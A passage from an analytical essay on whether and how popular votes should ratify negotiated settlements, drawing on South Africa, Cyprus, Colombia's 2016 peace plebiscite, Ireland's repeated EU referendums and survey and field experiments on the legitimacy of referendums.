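An early vote removes much of the risk of involuntary defection. The African National Congress (ANC), the main party on the other side, could bargain knowing that a white referendum was unlikely to overturn the result. A leader can also choose a moment when he is popular. And because only white South Africans were voting, the ANC could help. Nelson Mandela publicly reassured white farmers about their land, which might have been harder if he had been fighting his own referendum. In Cyprus each community's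 campaign was promoting the plan to its own voters, and claims of victory on one side could alarm people on the other.

Voters lose control over the terms if they vote before the talks. In the example of the developer and the safety group, a vote with an uncertain outcome on the finished specification raised its strictness from 0.3 to 0.4. If voters instead approve the talks before anyone has proposed a number, their approval cannot depend on it, and the strictness goes back to 0.3.

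Promises made during the campaign may restrain the negotiator a little. De Klerk's critics later accused him of breaking his campaign promises, because the final constitution did not contain the permanent power-sharing that white voters had expected. But those voters had no vote to enforce the promise, and de Klerk himself decided whether the settlement had changed enough to need another referendum. The referendum also excluded everyone who was not white. The ANC tolerated it as a way of settling an argument among white voters, and said it should be the country's last racial ballot.

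Loizides suggests that Cyprus could have held a similar mandate vote after the EU summit of December 2002, when the Greek Cypriot president, Glafkos Clerides, favoured a settlement and had an approval rating of 82.6 per cent. The vote might have committed Greek Cypriots to an improved version of the plan before Papadopoulos came to power.

That is possible, but the same evidence gives reasons to doubt it. Clerides lost the presidential election to Papadopoulos about two months after the summit, so his popularity did not even win him re-election. Greek Cypriots already knew by then that they would join the EU, and half of them opposed the plan. The South African vote also differed from the Cypriot ones in more than timing, since many white voters feared that a No would bring violence and sanctions. Hardliners can use a mandate too, as Bosnian Serb leaders did in 1994 when they held a vote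 that helped them refuse a peace plan.

### Surveying voters before closing a deal

Negotiators who don't want to ask voters for an open-ended mandate can try to find out in advance which terms would pass. Ordinary polls can mislead them by asking about one clause at a time. *Coping with Spoilers in Northern Ireland* cites surveys by Khalil Shikaki and Yaacov Shamir in which Israelis and Palestinians rejected the proposals on Jerusalem, refugees and borders when asked about each separately, but majorities on both sides supported them as a package.

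A conjoint survey is designed to measure such trades. It shows people pairs of complete packages whose features vary at random and asks which they prefer. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers the chance that people choose a package.

In *Citizens and Peace Mediations in Divided Societies*, Loizides, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) used this method with 817 Greek Cypriots and 804 Turkish Cypriots between November 2019 and March 2020. Each package covered the federal government, territory, compensation for people who had lost or would lose property, the body that would monitor the deal, and the supreme court, and each of these features had four or five versions. Each respondent chose between two packages five times.

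The two communities disagreed about territory and monitoring. Leaving the town of Morphou under Turkish Cypriot control, instead of returning it, made Greek Cypriots about 12 percentage points less likely to choose a package and Turkish Cypriots about 11 points more likely. Replacing Greece, Turkey and Britain as guarantors with other EU countries made Greek Cypriots about 15 points more likely to choose a package and Turkish Cypriots about 9 points less likely. Generous compensation made both communities more likely to choose a package. The design of the federal government, which negotiators had argued over for decades, hardly affected choices in either community. Sudulich et al. (2026) also report in *Shaping sustainable peace* that power-sharing institutions did not matter to the people they surveyed.

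These differences make trades possible. Making Morphou and another disputed area federal territory, for instance, gained some support among Turkish Cypriots and lost almost none among Greek Cypriots. Loizides and colleagues used their estimates to simulate support for the Annan Plan, a 2017 proposal by Secretary-General António Guterres, and two packages of their own that combined high compensation with new guarantors. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

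| Package | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|
| Annan Plan | 33% (28–37) | 46% (41–50) |
| Guterres package | 47% (42–51) | 45% (40–50) |
| New Deal 1 | 65% (61–70) | 53% (48–57) |
| New Deal 2 | 58% (53–63) | 55% (51–60) |

Of the two new packages, only New Deal 2, which would use NATO as a guarantor, has support safely above half in each community, according to the figures in Loizides and colleagues. They conclude that New Deal 1 does too, but its range among Turkish Cypriots goes down to 48 per cent.

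A bigger problem with reading these numbers as forecasts of a referendum is that respondents had to choose one of the two packages in every pair. If everyone in a community meant to vote No to every possible settlement, they would still have picked the less bad package each time, and the better packages would still have scored above 50 per cent. The 65 per cent for New Deal 1 means that Greek Cypriots would choose it over a typical rival package about two times in three, not that 65 per cent would choose it over no settlement.

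Loizides and colleagues acknowledge that making respondents choose between two packages is a limitation, but reply that referendums force a choice too. In a referendum, though, the choice is between one package and the fallback, which for Greek Cypriots was the more attractive option in 2004. The survey also asked people how likely they were to vote for their chosen package in a future referendum. That is closer to what a negotiator needs to know, but the simulated figures come from the choices between pairs.

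Comparing the simulations with real votes gives limited reassurance about the method. In the simulation, the Annan Plan gets 33 per cent among Greek Cypriots, who gave it 24 per cent in 2004, and 46 per cent among Turkish Cypriots, who gave it 65 per cent. Opinion may well have changed in nearly sixteen years, particularly among Turkish Cypriots, for whom EU accession was no longer a week away. The 2004 result is therefore a poor test of the method, whose accuracy remains unconfirmed. Loizides and colleagues also compare the Guterres package's 45 per cent among Turkish Cypriots with the 48 per cent that Mustafa Akıncı, who supported it, won in the 2020 leadership election, but people choose a leader for many reasons besides his position on a settlement.

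Surveys like this one don't include a campaign. Respondents had not heard a president tell them to vote No, and the compensation figures were hypothetical, with nobody asking who would pay. Opinion of the status quo, the fallback if a vote fails, also changes over time. According to *Substance, Process and CBMs*, a report on Greek Cypriot polling by the newspaper Politis, rejection of the status quo reached 79.4 per cent during the tensions of 2020 and fell in calmer periods, so a package that would pass in a crisis might fail a year later.

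Conjoint surveys are therefore better at comparing packages than at predicting a result. They can show negotiators which concessions would lose little support and which clauses matter less to voters than to politicians. To predict a vote, a survey would at least have to offer the fallback alongside each package and show respondents both campaigns' strongest arguments before they choose.

A good survey would give the developer and the safety group estimates to replace the invented chances of approval, which could help them avoid proposing a rule that would fail. They would also learn the loosest rule that voters would accept, and could then propose it, as Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter would. If the negotiators commission a survey, they should publish it before they close the deal, so that outsiders can see whether voters would have preferred a stricter rule to the one on the ballot.

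## After a rejection: Colombia in 2016

On 2 October 2016 Colombians rejected a peace agreement between the government and the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army, by about 53,000 votes out of 13 million. The settlement survived, unlike the Annan Plan. The two sides rewrote parts of the text, and Congress approved the new version within two months, without a second popular vote. Colombians still disagree about whether that respected the result or bypassed it.

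The war had begun in 1964 and killed about 220,000 people. Public talks, held mostly in Havana, began in 2012 and ended on 24 August 2016. They produced a 297-page text on land reform, the FARC's move into politics, disarmament, drug crops and justice for victims. The most disputed section, on justice, set up a special court for the worst crimes, and fighters who confessed fully would face limits on their liberty instead of prison.

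### A vote that the constitution did not require

The government could have carried out the agreement through constitutional amendments, laws and decrees, as the legal scholar Bernal (2022) points out in *El plebiscito por la paz en Colombia*. But in 2013 President Juan Manuel Santos had promised a popular vote. According to Rodríguez-Raga's *Colombia* (2017), Santos wanted to make it politically harder for a future government to abandon the deal. The FARC preferred an elected assembly that would rewrite the constitution, and accepted a plebiscite only in June 2016.

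Congress then gave the optional vote a legal function. It passed a constitutional amendment creating a "fast track" for the many laws the agreement needed. Changes to the constitution would go through four debates instead of the usual eight, and the president could issue decrees with the force of law for 180 days. These powers would begin only after "popular ratification" of the agreement, which the amendment did not define.

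For approval, the plebiscite law required Yes votes to outnumber No votes and to exceed 13 per cent of the electoral roll. Bernal calls the second requirement a turnout threshold, but it counted only Yes votes, according to the law's text in the Constitutional Court's summary of its ruling on the plebiscite (Corte Constitucional, *Comunicado No. 30*, 2016). With nearly 35 million people on the roll, Yes needed just over 4.5 million votes. It won about 6.4 million, or 18 per cent of the roll, so the threshold did not cause the defeat.

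An ordinary plebiscite needed a turnout of half the roll. The Court considered this unrealistic, saying that no national election in recent decades had reached that level. It accepted the 13 per cent threshold because it works much like the rule for referendums on constitutional amendments, which requires more than a quarter of the roll to vote. A bare majority at that turnout is about 12.5 per cent of the roll. Under the ordinary rule, the 37.4 per cent turnout would have defeated the agreement even if most voters had said Yes.

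### What the Court said a No would mean

The Court approved most of the plebiscite law on 18 July, eleven weeks before the vote. It treated the agreement as a political decision by the president, so a Yes vote would not make any of the text law. A Yes would, however, oblige the president to carry out the agreement, and only another popular vote could withdraw the people's approval. The bill would also have bound Congress and other state bodies, but the Court removed that clause to preserve the separation of powers.

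A No vote would make it legally impossible to implement that particular agreement. The president could still negotiate a different one, and he and Congress could decide to put it to a popular vote. Bernal, who later became a judge on the Court, thinks the ruling obliged the government to hold a second plebiscite, but according to the Court's summary, a second vote was optional.

Two judges raised objections that mattered more after the result. Alberto Rojas Ríos argued that peace is a fundamental right, which the constitution protects from majorities, so it should not depend on people who vote against it or stay at home. Alejandro Linares Cantillo wanted the Court to say that a majority on either side would bind the president if it exceeded the threshold. The No side, with slightly more votes than Yes, would have met that test.

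The ruling also differed from the government's account of what would follow a No vote. Santos and his negotiators told voters there was no Plan B, but the Court had confirmed that the law allowed a new deal. Álvaro Uribe, the former president who led the No side, said he supported peace on better terms. Suppose a voter values the agreement at 4 points, a return to war at 0 and a tougher agreement at 6. She should vote No if she thinks the chance of getting the tougher agreement if No wins is above two in three. Santos in effect put that chance at zero, while Uribe's supporters could put it much higher.

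### Why No won

The ballot paper asked voters whether they supported the "Final Agreement to End the Conflict and Build a Stable and Lasting Peace", according to the decree quoted in Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-030/18* (2018). The wording favoured Yes and most late polls predicted a comfortable Yes victory, but No won with 50.21 per cent.

If 27,000 people, about one voter in 480, had switched from No to Yes, the agreement would have passed. Almost any influence on the vote could therefore have decided the result, so evidence that something moved votes does not show that it was the main reason No won.

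Places where the war had been worst often voted Yes by large margins. In Bojayá, where a FARC mortar killed dozens of people sheltering in a church in 2002, about 96 per cent voted Yes. International Crisis Group's *In the Shadow of “No”* (2017) cites a comparison of local results by Leopoldo Fergusson and Carlos Molina, who found that areas that more people had fled tended to vote Yes. When they also counted other kinds of victims, the pattern was no longer clear.

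Results for whole areas cannot show how individual victims voted. Displacement figures count people who left, and those who stayed may have had different views. Poorer and more remote areas also tended to vote Yes, so the effect of violence is hard to separate from that of poverty or distance from the cities. In Bogotá, however, poorer voters strongly favoured No.

Party loyalty probably mattered a great deal. Uribe's supporters were more likely to vote than other Colombians, and the plebiscite let them vote against both Santos and the FARC. In a December 2016 Gallup poll, 57 per cent viewed Uribe favourably, whereas Santos's approval had fallen to about 20 per cent earlier that year. The parties that supported Santos relied on local politicians and powerful families to bring out voters. Those networks worked less well in a vote on a single issue, and the parties did not fully use them.

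The objections to the agreement itself are harder to measure. Uribe's supporters hated the idea of FARC leaders entering politics, and the No campaign told voters guerrillas would escape punishment. Some churches claimed the agreement contained a "gender ideology" that threatened the family, apparently because of clauses on women and on gay and transgender victims. Estimates of how many votes evangelical churches brought to the No side range from one to two million, but International Crisis Group notes that nobody can know the figure.

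The No campaign's manager, Juan Carlos Vélez, told a newspaper after the vote that his side had tried to make people angry instead of explaining the peace agreement. It adapted its messages to each audience and warned some poorer and older voters that the government would cut their subsidies or pensions. The Yes campaign spent more time on the agreement's contents, though it also warned that a No vote could bring back the war. The Yes side's lead in the polls may have persuaded some supporters that they didn't need to vote.

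Bad weather may also have changed the result. Hurricane Matthew affected 37 municipalities near the Caribbean coast on polling day, according to a dissenting legal opinion published by Sur (2016). Most of the coast voted Yes by about 60 to 40. If the storm kept about 265,000 people at home who would have split the same way, their votes would have cancelled the No side's lead. The opinion compares turnout with the 44 per cent average for the three previous national elections, but turnout could have fallen for many other reasons.

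Some of the weakness began during the talks. Katy Collin, who studies peace referendums, wrote in Good Authority (2016) that Santos had followed Northern Ireland's peace process and used British advisers. But the Havana talks took place far from Colombian society, and the two previous presidents opposed the resulting deal. This fits Amaral's finding that support is higher when more parties take part in the talks. Colombia's excluded side could win a national vote, unlike the main party that walked out of Northern Ireland's talks, which represented a minority.

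### Six weeks of renegotiation

Five days after the vote, the government and the FARC jointly acknowledged that most voters had chosen No and promised to consider changes. They also kept their ceasefire. Santos won the Nobel Peace Prize the same day, and large crowds marched to call for a quick agreement.

Valencia (2016), in *The Depth and Solution of the Political Crisis in Colombia*, gave a 20 per cent chance to a pact that included the opposition, 40 per cent to Santos abandoning the deal to reunite with the right, and 40 per cent to talks with the right failing and Santos turning to Congress. The last is close to what happened.

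The No vote did not show the negotiators which clauses to change, so the politicians who had campaigned for No proposed the changes. International Crisis Group counted more than 260 items from at least ten sources in the first complete document sent to Havana, while Rodríguez-Raga puts the total at about 500 proposals. Some contradicted each other, and others, particularly on land reform, reflected political interests more than the concerns of many No voters.

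Uribe wanted three-way talks with the government and the FARC, but the government refused. Its negotiators met the opposition in Bogotá, flew to Havana to bargain with the FARC, and then reported back. The government thought its opponents wanted to drag out the talks until the 2018 presidential election, and the opposition doubted that government negotiators would argue its case properly.

The government and the FARC also had more reason to hurry than the opposition did. They had designed the ceasefire to last only three months, and fighters were waiting in temporary camps. The opposition could wait, like the patient ratifier in Humphreys' model, but the government had another way to get the agreement approved, which limited what the opposition could gain by waiting.

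The two sides announced a new agreement on 12 November. It gave the opposition part of what it had asked for, as International Crisis Group's account shows:

| Opposition demand | Revised agreement |
|---|---|
| Harsher punishment for FARC leaders | No prison, but those convicted had to live in a particular village under UN supervision while doing work to repair the harm |
| No public office until a sentence was complete | Refused, and the FARC kept its guaranteed seats in Congress |
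| FARC assets to pay for reparations | Accepted |
| Special court inside the ordinary justice system | Links to the ordinary system, and no foreign judges |
| No amnesty for drug trafficking | Judges could find that traffickers had acted for personal gain |
| No constitutional rank for the agreement | Accepted |
| Protection for landowners | Safeguards for people who had bought land in good faith, but no permanent presumption that every buyer had done so |
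| Removal of "gender ideology" | A definition based on equal rights for men and women, and explicit respect for religious liberty |

The FARC refused to give up the right to stand for office because it saw the purpose of the talks as turning an armed movement into a political one. Uribe's published demands had been fairly moderate on this. He would have let the FARC hold ten guaranteed seats for eight years if nobody accused of war crimes filled them, though that condition would have excluded much of its leadership.

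How much the text changed depends on how changes are counted. The government said it had altered 56 of the 57 topics the opposition had raised. International Crisis Group, citing research by Colombia's Fundación Ideas para la Paz, reports that the new text included 58 per cent of the opposition's original public proposals, in whole or in part. Of the 58 proposals that would have changed both a provision and the reasoning behind it, the negotiators accepted 21 fully and 6 partly, and rejected the other 31.

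Counts like these give every item equal weight, as Hug and König's count of the issues in the Amsterdam Treaty did, so a definition of gender counts as much as the right to hold office. Bernal thinks the essence of the agreement survived. International Crisis Group calls the changes more than cosmetic. Both can be right, because the parties changed many provisions but kept the central exchange, in which the FARC gave up its weapons for a place in politics and reduced punishment.

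### Congress in place of a second plebiscite

The No leaders expected to discuss the new text before anyone signed it. They met the government on the evening of 21 November, and the meeting ended in complete disagreement. The president and the FARC's commander signed the agreement three days later. The opposition had not taken part in the Havana talks or signed anything, so it had made no commitment to defend the result.

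Santos then sent the agreement to Congress. The Council of State, which advises the government on legal questions, had supported this route, according to Sur. On 29 November the Senate approved the agreement by 75 votes to 0, and the House of Representatives followed the next day by 130 to 0. Opponents took part in the debates but didn't vote, saying Congress had no authority to approve the deal.

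The votes in Congress were less impressive than they look. Congress had not negotiated the settlement, but Santos, who had, could count on his coalition's majority in both houses. Colombians had elected this Congress in 2014, more than two years before there was an agreement, and the No side could not gain seats from its victory until 2018.

The government still needed a ruling on the fast track, which required "popular ratification". The Court had never given the phrase a closed definition, as Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-699/16* (2016) acknowledges. Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 52* (2016), its summary of that ruling of 13 December, sets out five features:

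- It is a process and not a single event.
- Citizens take part in it directly.
- The authorities respect, interpret and develop the result in good faith while seeking wider agreement.
- A body with democratic authority may bring the process to an end through a free and deliberative decision.
- Citizens may have further chances to take part later.

On this view, the people had used their vote to order changes, and elected authorities could legitimately complete the process. The Court left it to a body such as Congress to decide whether the process had met these conditions. In 2017 the Court agreed that the process had met them, according to the opening summary of Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-160/17* (2017).

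One judge, Luis Guillermo Guerrero Pérez, dissented. He argued that Congress had accepted the fast track's shortcuts only because the people were to approve the agreement first, and that without that approval the amendment weakened the constitution's checks on the president. He thought the majority had turned a decision by the people into a consultation and let Congress decide what the people had meant.

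His objection exposes the weakest part of the ruling. The only direct vote in the process was a No, and the Court allowed it to count towards popular ratification. It is reasonable to say that voters who reject a text have not rejected every later version of it, but harder to say that they have helped to approve one. The Court could have called the vote in Congress legislative ratification, but the fast-track amendment required popular ratification.

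There was a practical case for the ruling. Calling another plebiscite would have taken weeks or months, and FARC leaders had said they would return to war without the fast track. The ceasefire was fragile, and the army had killed two FARC fighters on 13 November. Rodríguez-Raga thinks a second plebiscite would have been very risky for peace, but still concludes that approval by an unpopular Congress left serious flaws in the agreement's legitimacy.

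### Two readings of the outcome

Torrijos Rivera and Arévalo-Ramírez (2017), in *Del plebiscito a la reforma*, argue that the No vote improved the agreement. The talks had excluded opposition parties, churches, retired soldiers and some victims' groups, and the plebiscite let them be heard. On this reading, the No campaign defended the country's institutions against changes that two parties had settled abroad.

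The revised text supports part of this. Victims gained a claim on the FARC's assets, and the agreement lost the constitutional rank that had alarmed lawyers. There is much less evidence that the changes widened support. In October the opposition was divided about what it wanted, but in November it united against the new agreement. Its complaint also became more serious, because it could now accuse the government of ignoring a vote as well as being soft on guerrillas.

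On the other reading, the government bypassed the voters, so the settlement lost authority. Political events since 2016 partly support this. Iván Duque, a senator from Uribe's party, was among those who challenged the fast track in the case that led to Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-332/17* (2017). The Court's ruling that May removed two fast-track rules, one that barred Congress from amending bills without the government's consent and one that required a vote on each bill as a whole. Later that year Congress failed to pass a promised measure to give victims in the war zones 16 seats, and it took another ruling, in 2021, to create them.

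Duque won the presidency in 2018 after promising to change the agreement. In 2019 he refused to sign the law governing the special court and sent six of its articles back to Congress. Congress did not uphold his objections, so he had to sign. He slowed parts of the agreement but did not repeal it.

A 2017 constitutional amendment helped to protect the agreement by obliging the state to carry it out in good faith for three full presidential terms, until 2030. A Yes in the plebiscite would have protected it differently, since only another popular vote could have undone that mandate, but the Court had ruled that the mandate would bind only the president. The amendment also binds Congress, so in that respect the agreement may have ended up with stronger legal protection than a Yes would have given it.

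The main exchange has largely held. By the end of 2017 the FARC had handed almost 9,000 weapons to the United Nations and become a political party. Its guaranteed seats ran from 2018 to July 2026. In 2019 Iván Márquez, who had led its negotiators in Havana, returned to war with a group of dissidents, but most former fighters did not follow him. Protection for those who disarmed has been a serious failure, with more than 400 killed by 2024.

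Other promises have moved slowly. The Peace Accords Matrix team, which monitors the agreement, divided it into 578 commitments and found about 32 per cent of them complete in late 2023, up from about 30 per cent two years earlier. Rural reform was among the slowest parts. Progress stayed slow even after Gustavo Petro, a former guerrilla and a supporter of the agreement, became president in August 2022. This suggests that the cost of the reforms, weak institutions and other armed groups are as much to blame as doubts about the agreement's authority after the lost plebiscite.

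The No side's main gain on punishment was that the renegotiation made the restrictions on people sentenced by the special court more precise. The court passed its first sentences on former FARC leaders in September 2025. It ordered seven of them to spend eight years on work to repair the harm done by kidnappings, with limits on their freedom of movement and no prison. Many people who voted No because of the justice terms would still object to that result.

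Nobody can know what would have happened if 27,000 people had voted differently. Uribe's party would still have opposed the agreement after such a narrow Yes, and Duque could still have won in 2018. The opposition would have lost its best argument, that the government had ignored the voters, but it would probably have kept most of its supporters. The evidence therefore suggests that the way Congress ratified the agreement made the dispute more bitter, but there is only weak evidence that it changed how much of the deal the state carried out.

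### Asking the people again in Ireland

The Irish government has twice taken a rejected EU treaty back to its voters. Ratifying these treaties required changing the constitution, which only a referendum can do, so the government could not rely on parliament alone.

Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty, which prepared the EU to admit new members, in June 2001. Many worried that it would threaten Ireland's military neutrality. The other governments refused to reopen the text but accepted a declaration on neutrality, and the Irish government added a clause to its own amendment barring the country from joining an EU common defence without another referendum. After voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, Ireland obtained guarantees on tax, neutrality and ethical questions such as abortion, and a promise that every country would keep its own member of the European Commission. The text of that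 treaty did not change either.

| Referendum | Turnout | Yes votes | No votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, June 2001 | 35% | 453,000 | 529,000 |
| Nice, October 2002 | 49% | 906,000 | 535,000 |
| Lisbon, June 2008 | 53% | 752,000 | 862,000 |
| Lisbon, October 2009 | 59% | 1,214,000 | 595,000 |

The second Nice vote reversed the first mainly because more people took part. The No side won slightly more votes than before, and the Yes vote doubled. In the second Lisbon vote, about 268,000 fewer people voted No, so some voters must have changed their minds or stayed at home. The guarantees may have persuaded some of them, but the financial crisis, which began between the two votes, also made EU membership look more valuable.

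Critics complained that the government kept asking until it got the answer it wanted. They had a point, because governments seldom repeat a referendum they have won. If a settlement has a 40 per cent chance of passing in any one vote and the results are independent, two votes give it a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once, even if the deal is no better the second time.

But Irish voters also kept control, since they could have voted No again and knew what assurances their government had obtained since the first vote. Colombia's government changed more of the text than Ireland's partners did, yet it gave voters no chance to judge the changes. A second plebiscite would have answered the charge that the government had ignored voters, but it would have risked losing the agreement altogether.

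### The choices after a No

Negotiators whose settlement is voted down can abandon it, as happened in Cyprus. This follows the vote most literally, and it makes sense when the fallback is tolerable or when the objections concern the deal's central terms. In Colombia, it might have meant war for rural voters who had voted Yes, so many of the people harmed by the result would not have chosen it.

They can also renegotiate and vote again. For this to be fair, something voters objected to should have changed, and the new text or assurance should be public well before the second vote. Negotiators also need to find out what the objections were. Santos would have learned more about No voters from a survey taken soon after the first vote than from a list of objections from their leaders, who were already preparing for the next election.

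The remaining option is to change the ratifying body, as Colombia did. France and the Netherlands did the same after their voters rejected a proposed EU constitution in 2005. Governments moved most of its substance into the Lisbon Treaty, which both countries ratified through parliament in 2008. Such a change is easier to defend if the rules allowed it before the first vote and if the new body is independent of the people who negotiated the deal. The Colombian Court defined popular ratification ten weeks after the plebiscite, when everyone knew which definition would save the agreement.

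Leaving this option open also affects the original bargain. In the example of the developer and the safety group, the need for a vote with a chance of approval of x + 0.4 raised the Nash solution from 0.3 to 0.4. Now suppose both parties also believe that, after a No, there is an even chance that a friendlier body will approve the same specification. Their deal takes effect if voters approve it, or if voters reject it and the other body steps in. The chance of one or the other is

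(x + 0.4) + ½·(0.6 − x) = 0.7 + 0.5x

The Nash product becomes (0.7 + 0.5x)²·(0.6 − x)·x. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 2x² + 0.5x − 0.42 = 0, whose positive solution is x = 0.35.

An even chance of overriding the voters therefore removes half of the vote's effect on the specification before anyone has voted. If the override were certain, the solution would return to 0.3, as if there were no vote. Committing to a second vote on any revised text would leave the voters with more influence, but the parties would have to commit before they began to bargain.

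## Whether ratification makes a settlement more legitimate and durable

Bernal distinguishes three senses of legitimacy, and Colombians who called the revised 2016 agreement illegitimate could have had any of them in mind. A decision is legally valid if the competent authorities took it by the procedures the law requires. It has actual acceptance, the sociologist Max Weber's sense of legitimacy, if people recognise the authorities and go along with what they decide. It is worthy of acceptance if people have good reason to go along with it, whether or not they do.

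A vote can make a settlement legally valid, lead people to accept it, or give them good reason to accept it, and it can do one of these without the others. Northern Ireland's 1973 poll was legally valid, but nationalists did not accept it. Courts rule on legal validity, as Colombia's did when it let Congress complete the ratification. Whether a vote leads people to accept a settlement is an empirical question, and whether a Yes gives them good reason to accept it is a philosophical one.

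### Experiments on acceptance

Leaders usually choose when to hold a vote, which makes its effects hard to isolate. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 49 Indonesian villages to choose project proposals either at meetings or by plebiscite. The proposals were for a programme that paid for small projects such as roads and water systems. Typically, 9 to 15 hamlet representatives and some local leaders attended a meeting. About 80 per cent of the village voted in the plebiscites, roughly 20 times the usual attendance at meetings.

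Each village made one general proposal and one that only women chose. Voting did not change the type of general project that villages picked, but people in villages that held a plebiscite were much more satisfied with the project, thought the choice fairer, and were more willing to contribute labour or materials. The difference remained when Olken controlled for how well the project matched each person's preferences, so it seems to come from the voting itself.

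The plebiscites did change the women's projects. More of them went to poorer parts of the village, but the types of project were closer to what village elites wanted. Olken attributes this to elites having more influence in poorer areas over which projects were proposed, a stage the experiment did not change. Villagers also chose from several options, whereas people ratifying a settlement can only accept or reject it. The stakes were fairly low too, since a villager who wanted a well and got a road had not lost very much.

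Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, measured how much a vote helps people accept a result they dislike. They ran 27 main experiments in Sweden. In 18, people read about a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and the researchers varied who had made it and how. In the other nine, school classes received about $290 on average and had to give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a class celebration. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

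One experiment surveyed 312 adults recruited among bus and train travellers. Using a referendum instead of a decision by expert officials raised their willingness to accept the result by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while getting the result they wanted raised it by about 0.40. Esaiasson and colleagues found that the outcome had about twice the effect of the procedure across their experiments, so the gap in this case is larger than in most.

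A referendum raises the perceived fairness of a procedure much more than it raises willingness to accept the result. In the same experiment, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each point of perceived fairness corresponded to 0.378 points of acceptance, which implies a gain in acceptance of only 0.108. Eight of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts. Participants rated the vote significantly fairer in seven of them, but it significantly raised acceptance in only three, and in neither of the two that used real money. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two other survey experiments in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

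Olken's large effects and these small ones may both be right, because the votes replaced different ways of deciding. In Indonesia the alternative was a small meeting of local notables, in villages that had been democratic for only a few years. In Sweden it was usually a public agency or an elected council, which people may have trusted already. A vote probably adds most where people distrust the body that would otherwise decide. A private bargain between a company and a campaign group looks more like the Indonesian meeting than a Swedish council.

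Acceptance also depends on how the vote turns out. In *Conditional Legitimacy* (2019), Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues asked Norwegians about hypothetical referendums on EU membership that differed in turnout, majority size and outcome. Most people thought in general that a government should follow such a result, but their view of a particular referendum depended heavily on all three. In *Beyond the Ballot* (2024), a follow-up in seven European countries, majority size and turnout mattered again, and people worried about false majorities, in which voters do not reflect the whole public.

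If this carries over from EU membership to peace deals, Colombia's narrow No vote on a low turnout was a weak mandate, as a Yes by the same margin would have been. Santos would then have had less to gain from a narrow win than he seems to have assumed.

### What happens to settlements after a vote

Collin (2020), in *Peacemaking referendums*, studied 31 cases and interviewed people in Colombia, Cyprus, East Timor, Indonesia and South Sudan. She found that a referendum can be a powerful way to resolve the sovereignty disputes that drive many wars, but that it can also lead to mass violence, deepen polarisation and undermine the agreement it was meant to support. She concludes that referendums help when people design and run them well. This is hard to test unless good design is defined independently of how the case ended.

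Her cases include both kinds of result. In 1999 more than three-quarters of East Timor's voters chose independence from Indonesia, and militias linked to the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people around the time of the vote. East Timor remains independent. South Sudan's voters chose independence almost unanimously in 2011, but by the end of 2013 the new country's leaders were fighting a civil war against each other. The vote had settled who would govern the territory but not how its new rulers would share power.

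Such cases cannot show what would have happened without a vote, and leaders tend to call votes they expect to win, as de Klerk and Santos both did. Bernal writes that Colombia's government avoided a second plebiscite partly because it feared that voters would reject the revised agreement too.

Leaders' choice of which settlements to put to a vote can make ratification look useful even if it has no effect. Suppose leaders negotiate 100 settlements, half of them popular. Of the popular settlements, 80 per cent last, compared with 40 per cent of the unpopular ones. The leaders try to guess which are popular, and put 40 popular settlements and 10 unpopular ones to a vote. Voters approve the 40 and reject the 10.

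| | Number | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by voters | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Never put to a vote | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Rejected by voters | 10 | 0 |

The ratified settlements look far more durable, but voting has not made any of them last longer. It has ended four that would have lasted, since 40 per cent of the ten rejected settlements would have survived without a vote. A fair comparison has to count the rejected settlements as well as the ratified ones. Collin's list helps by including some referendums that the parties agreed to but never held, although there is no record of votes that leaders privately decided not to propose.

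Germann (2022), in *Pax Populi?*, made the most systematic attempt to deal with this problem. He studied 290 disputes between 1946 and 2012 in which an ethnic group wanted autonomy or independence. Of the 106 referendums held in these disputes, he counted 45 as mutually agreed, meaning that leaders on both sides publicly supported the vote and its terms. The other 61 were unilateral, and separatists called about three-quarters of them. He compared each dispute with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything that stays constant over time, such as terrain or long-standing hostility.

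The risk of a new separatist war was about 2 percentage points lower than otherwise in the year of a mutually agreed referendum and the year after, but about 11 points higher after a unilateral one. Both differences are large, since new wars began in only about 3 percent of the peaceful years in the data. Agreed votes also made a war already under way more than 40 points more likely to end, but that figure rests on only six referendums.

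The comparison cannot account for changes that happen just before a vote. Two sides that can agree on a referendum, its question and its electorate have usually begun to compromise already, and Germann's earlier thesis, *Pax Populi or Casus Belli?*, notes that agreed votes tend to happen in fairly peaceful settings. Agreed votes were also less often about outright secession (11 of 45, compared with 36 of 61 unilateral votes). Germann found similar results over somewhat shorter and longer periods, but his figures mainly show whether war breaks out soon after a vote and offer little evidence about whether a settlement lasts for decades.

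Germann also compares pairs of votes in the same place. In 1973 several British members of Parliament openly hoped that the Northern Irish poll would weaken those demanding a united Ireland. Nationalists would have preferred a vote across the whole island. After the 1998 vote, by contrast, Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party eventually joined the power-sharing government it had campaigned against. Germann credits the referendum with part of this, but the party did not share the leadership of that government with Sinn Féin until 2007, after another round of negotiations. He also mentions that the Real IRA, a splinter group, stopped fighting after the referendum, but the group declared its ceasefire after its bomb had killed 29 people in Omagh, and the bombing explains the ceasefire at least as well.

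Montenegro's independence vote in 2006 is a clearer example. Under EU mediation, supporters and opponents agreed that independence would need 55 per cent, a threshold that gave each side some hope of winning. Independence got 55.5 per cent on an 86 per cent turnout, about 2,000 votes more than it needed. Serbia accepted the result, and so did opponents in Montenegro after some protest. In the early 1990s, by contrast, the governments of Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia had called independence votes on their own authority. Serb minorities largely boycotted them, and war followed.

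### Agreeing to hold the vote

In late 2019 Germann tested how much agreement between governments matters, using volunteers on a British website that matched voters with parties. He asked them to imagine a second referendum on Scottish independence. Half read that the British and Scottish governments had agreed to hold it, and half that the Scottish government had gone ahead alone. The volunteers rated the referendum's fairness and their willingness to accept a vote for independence, both from 0 to 10. About 7,500 of them identified fully as English and 1,300 as Scottish.

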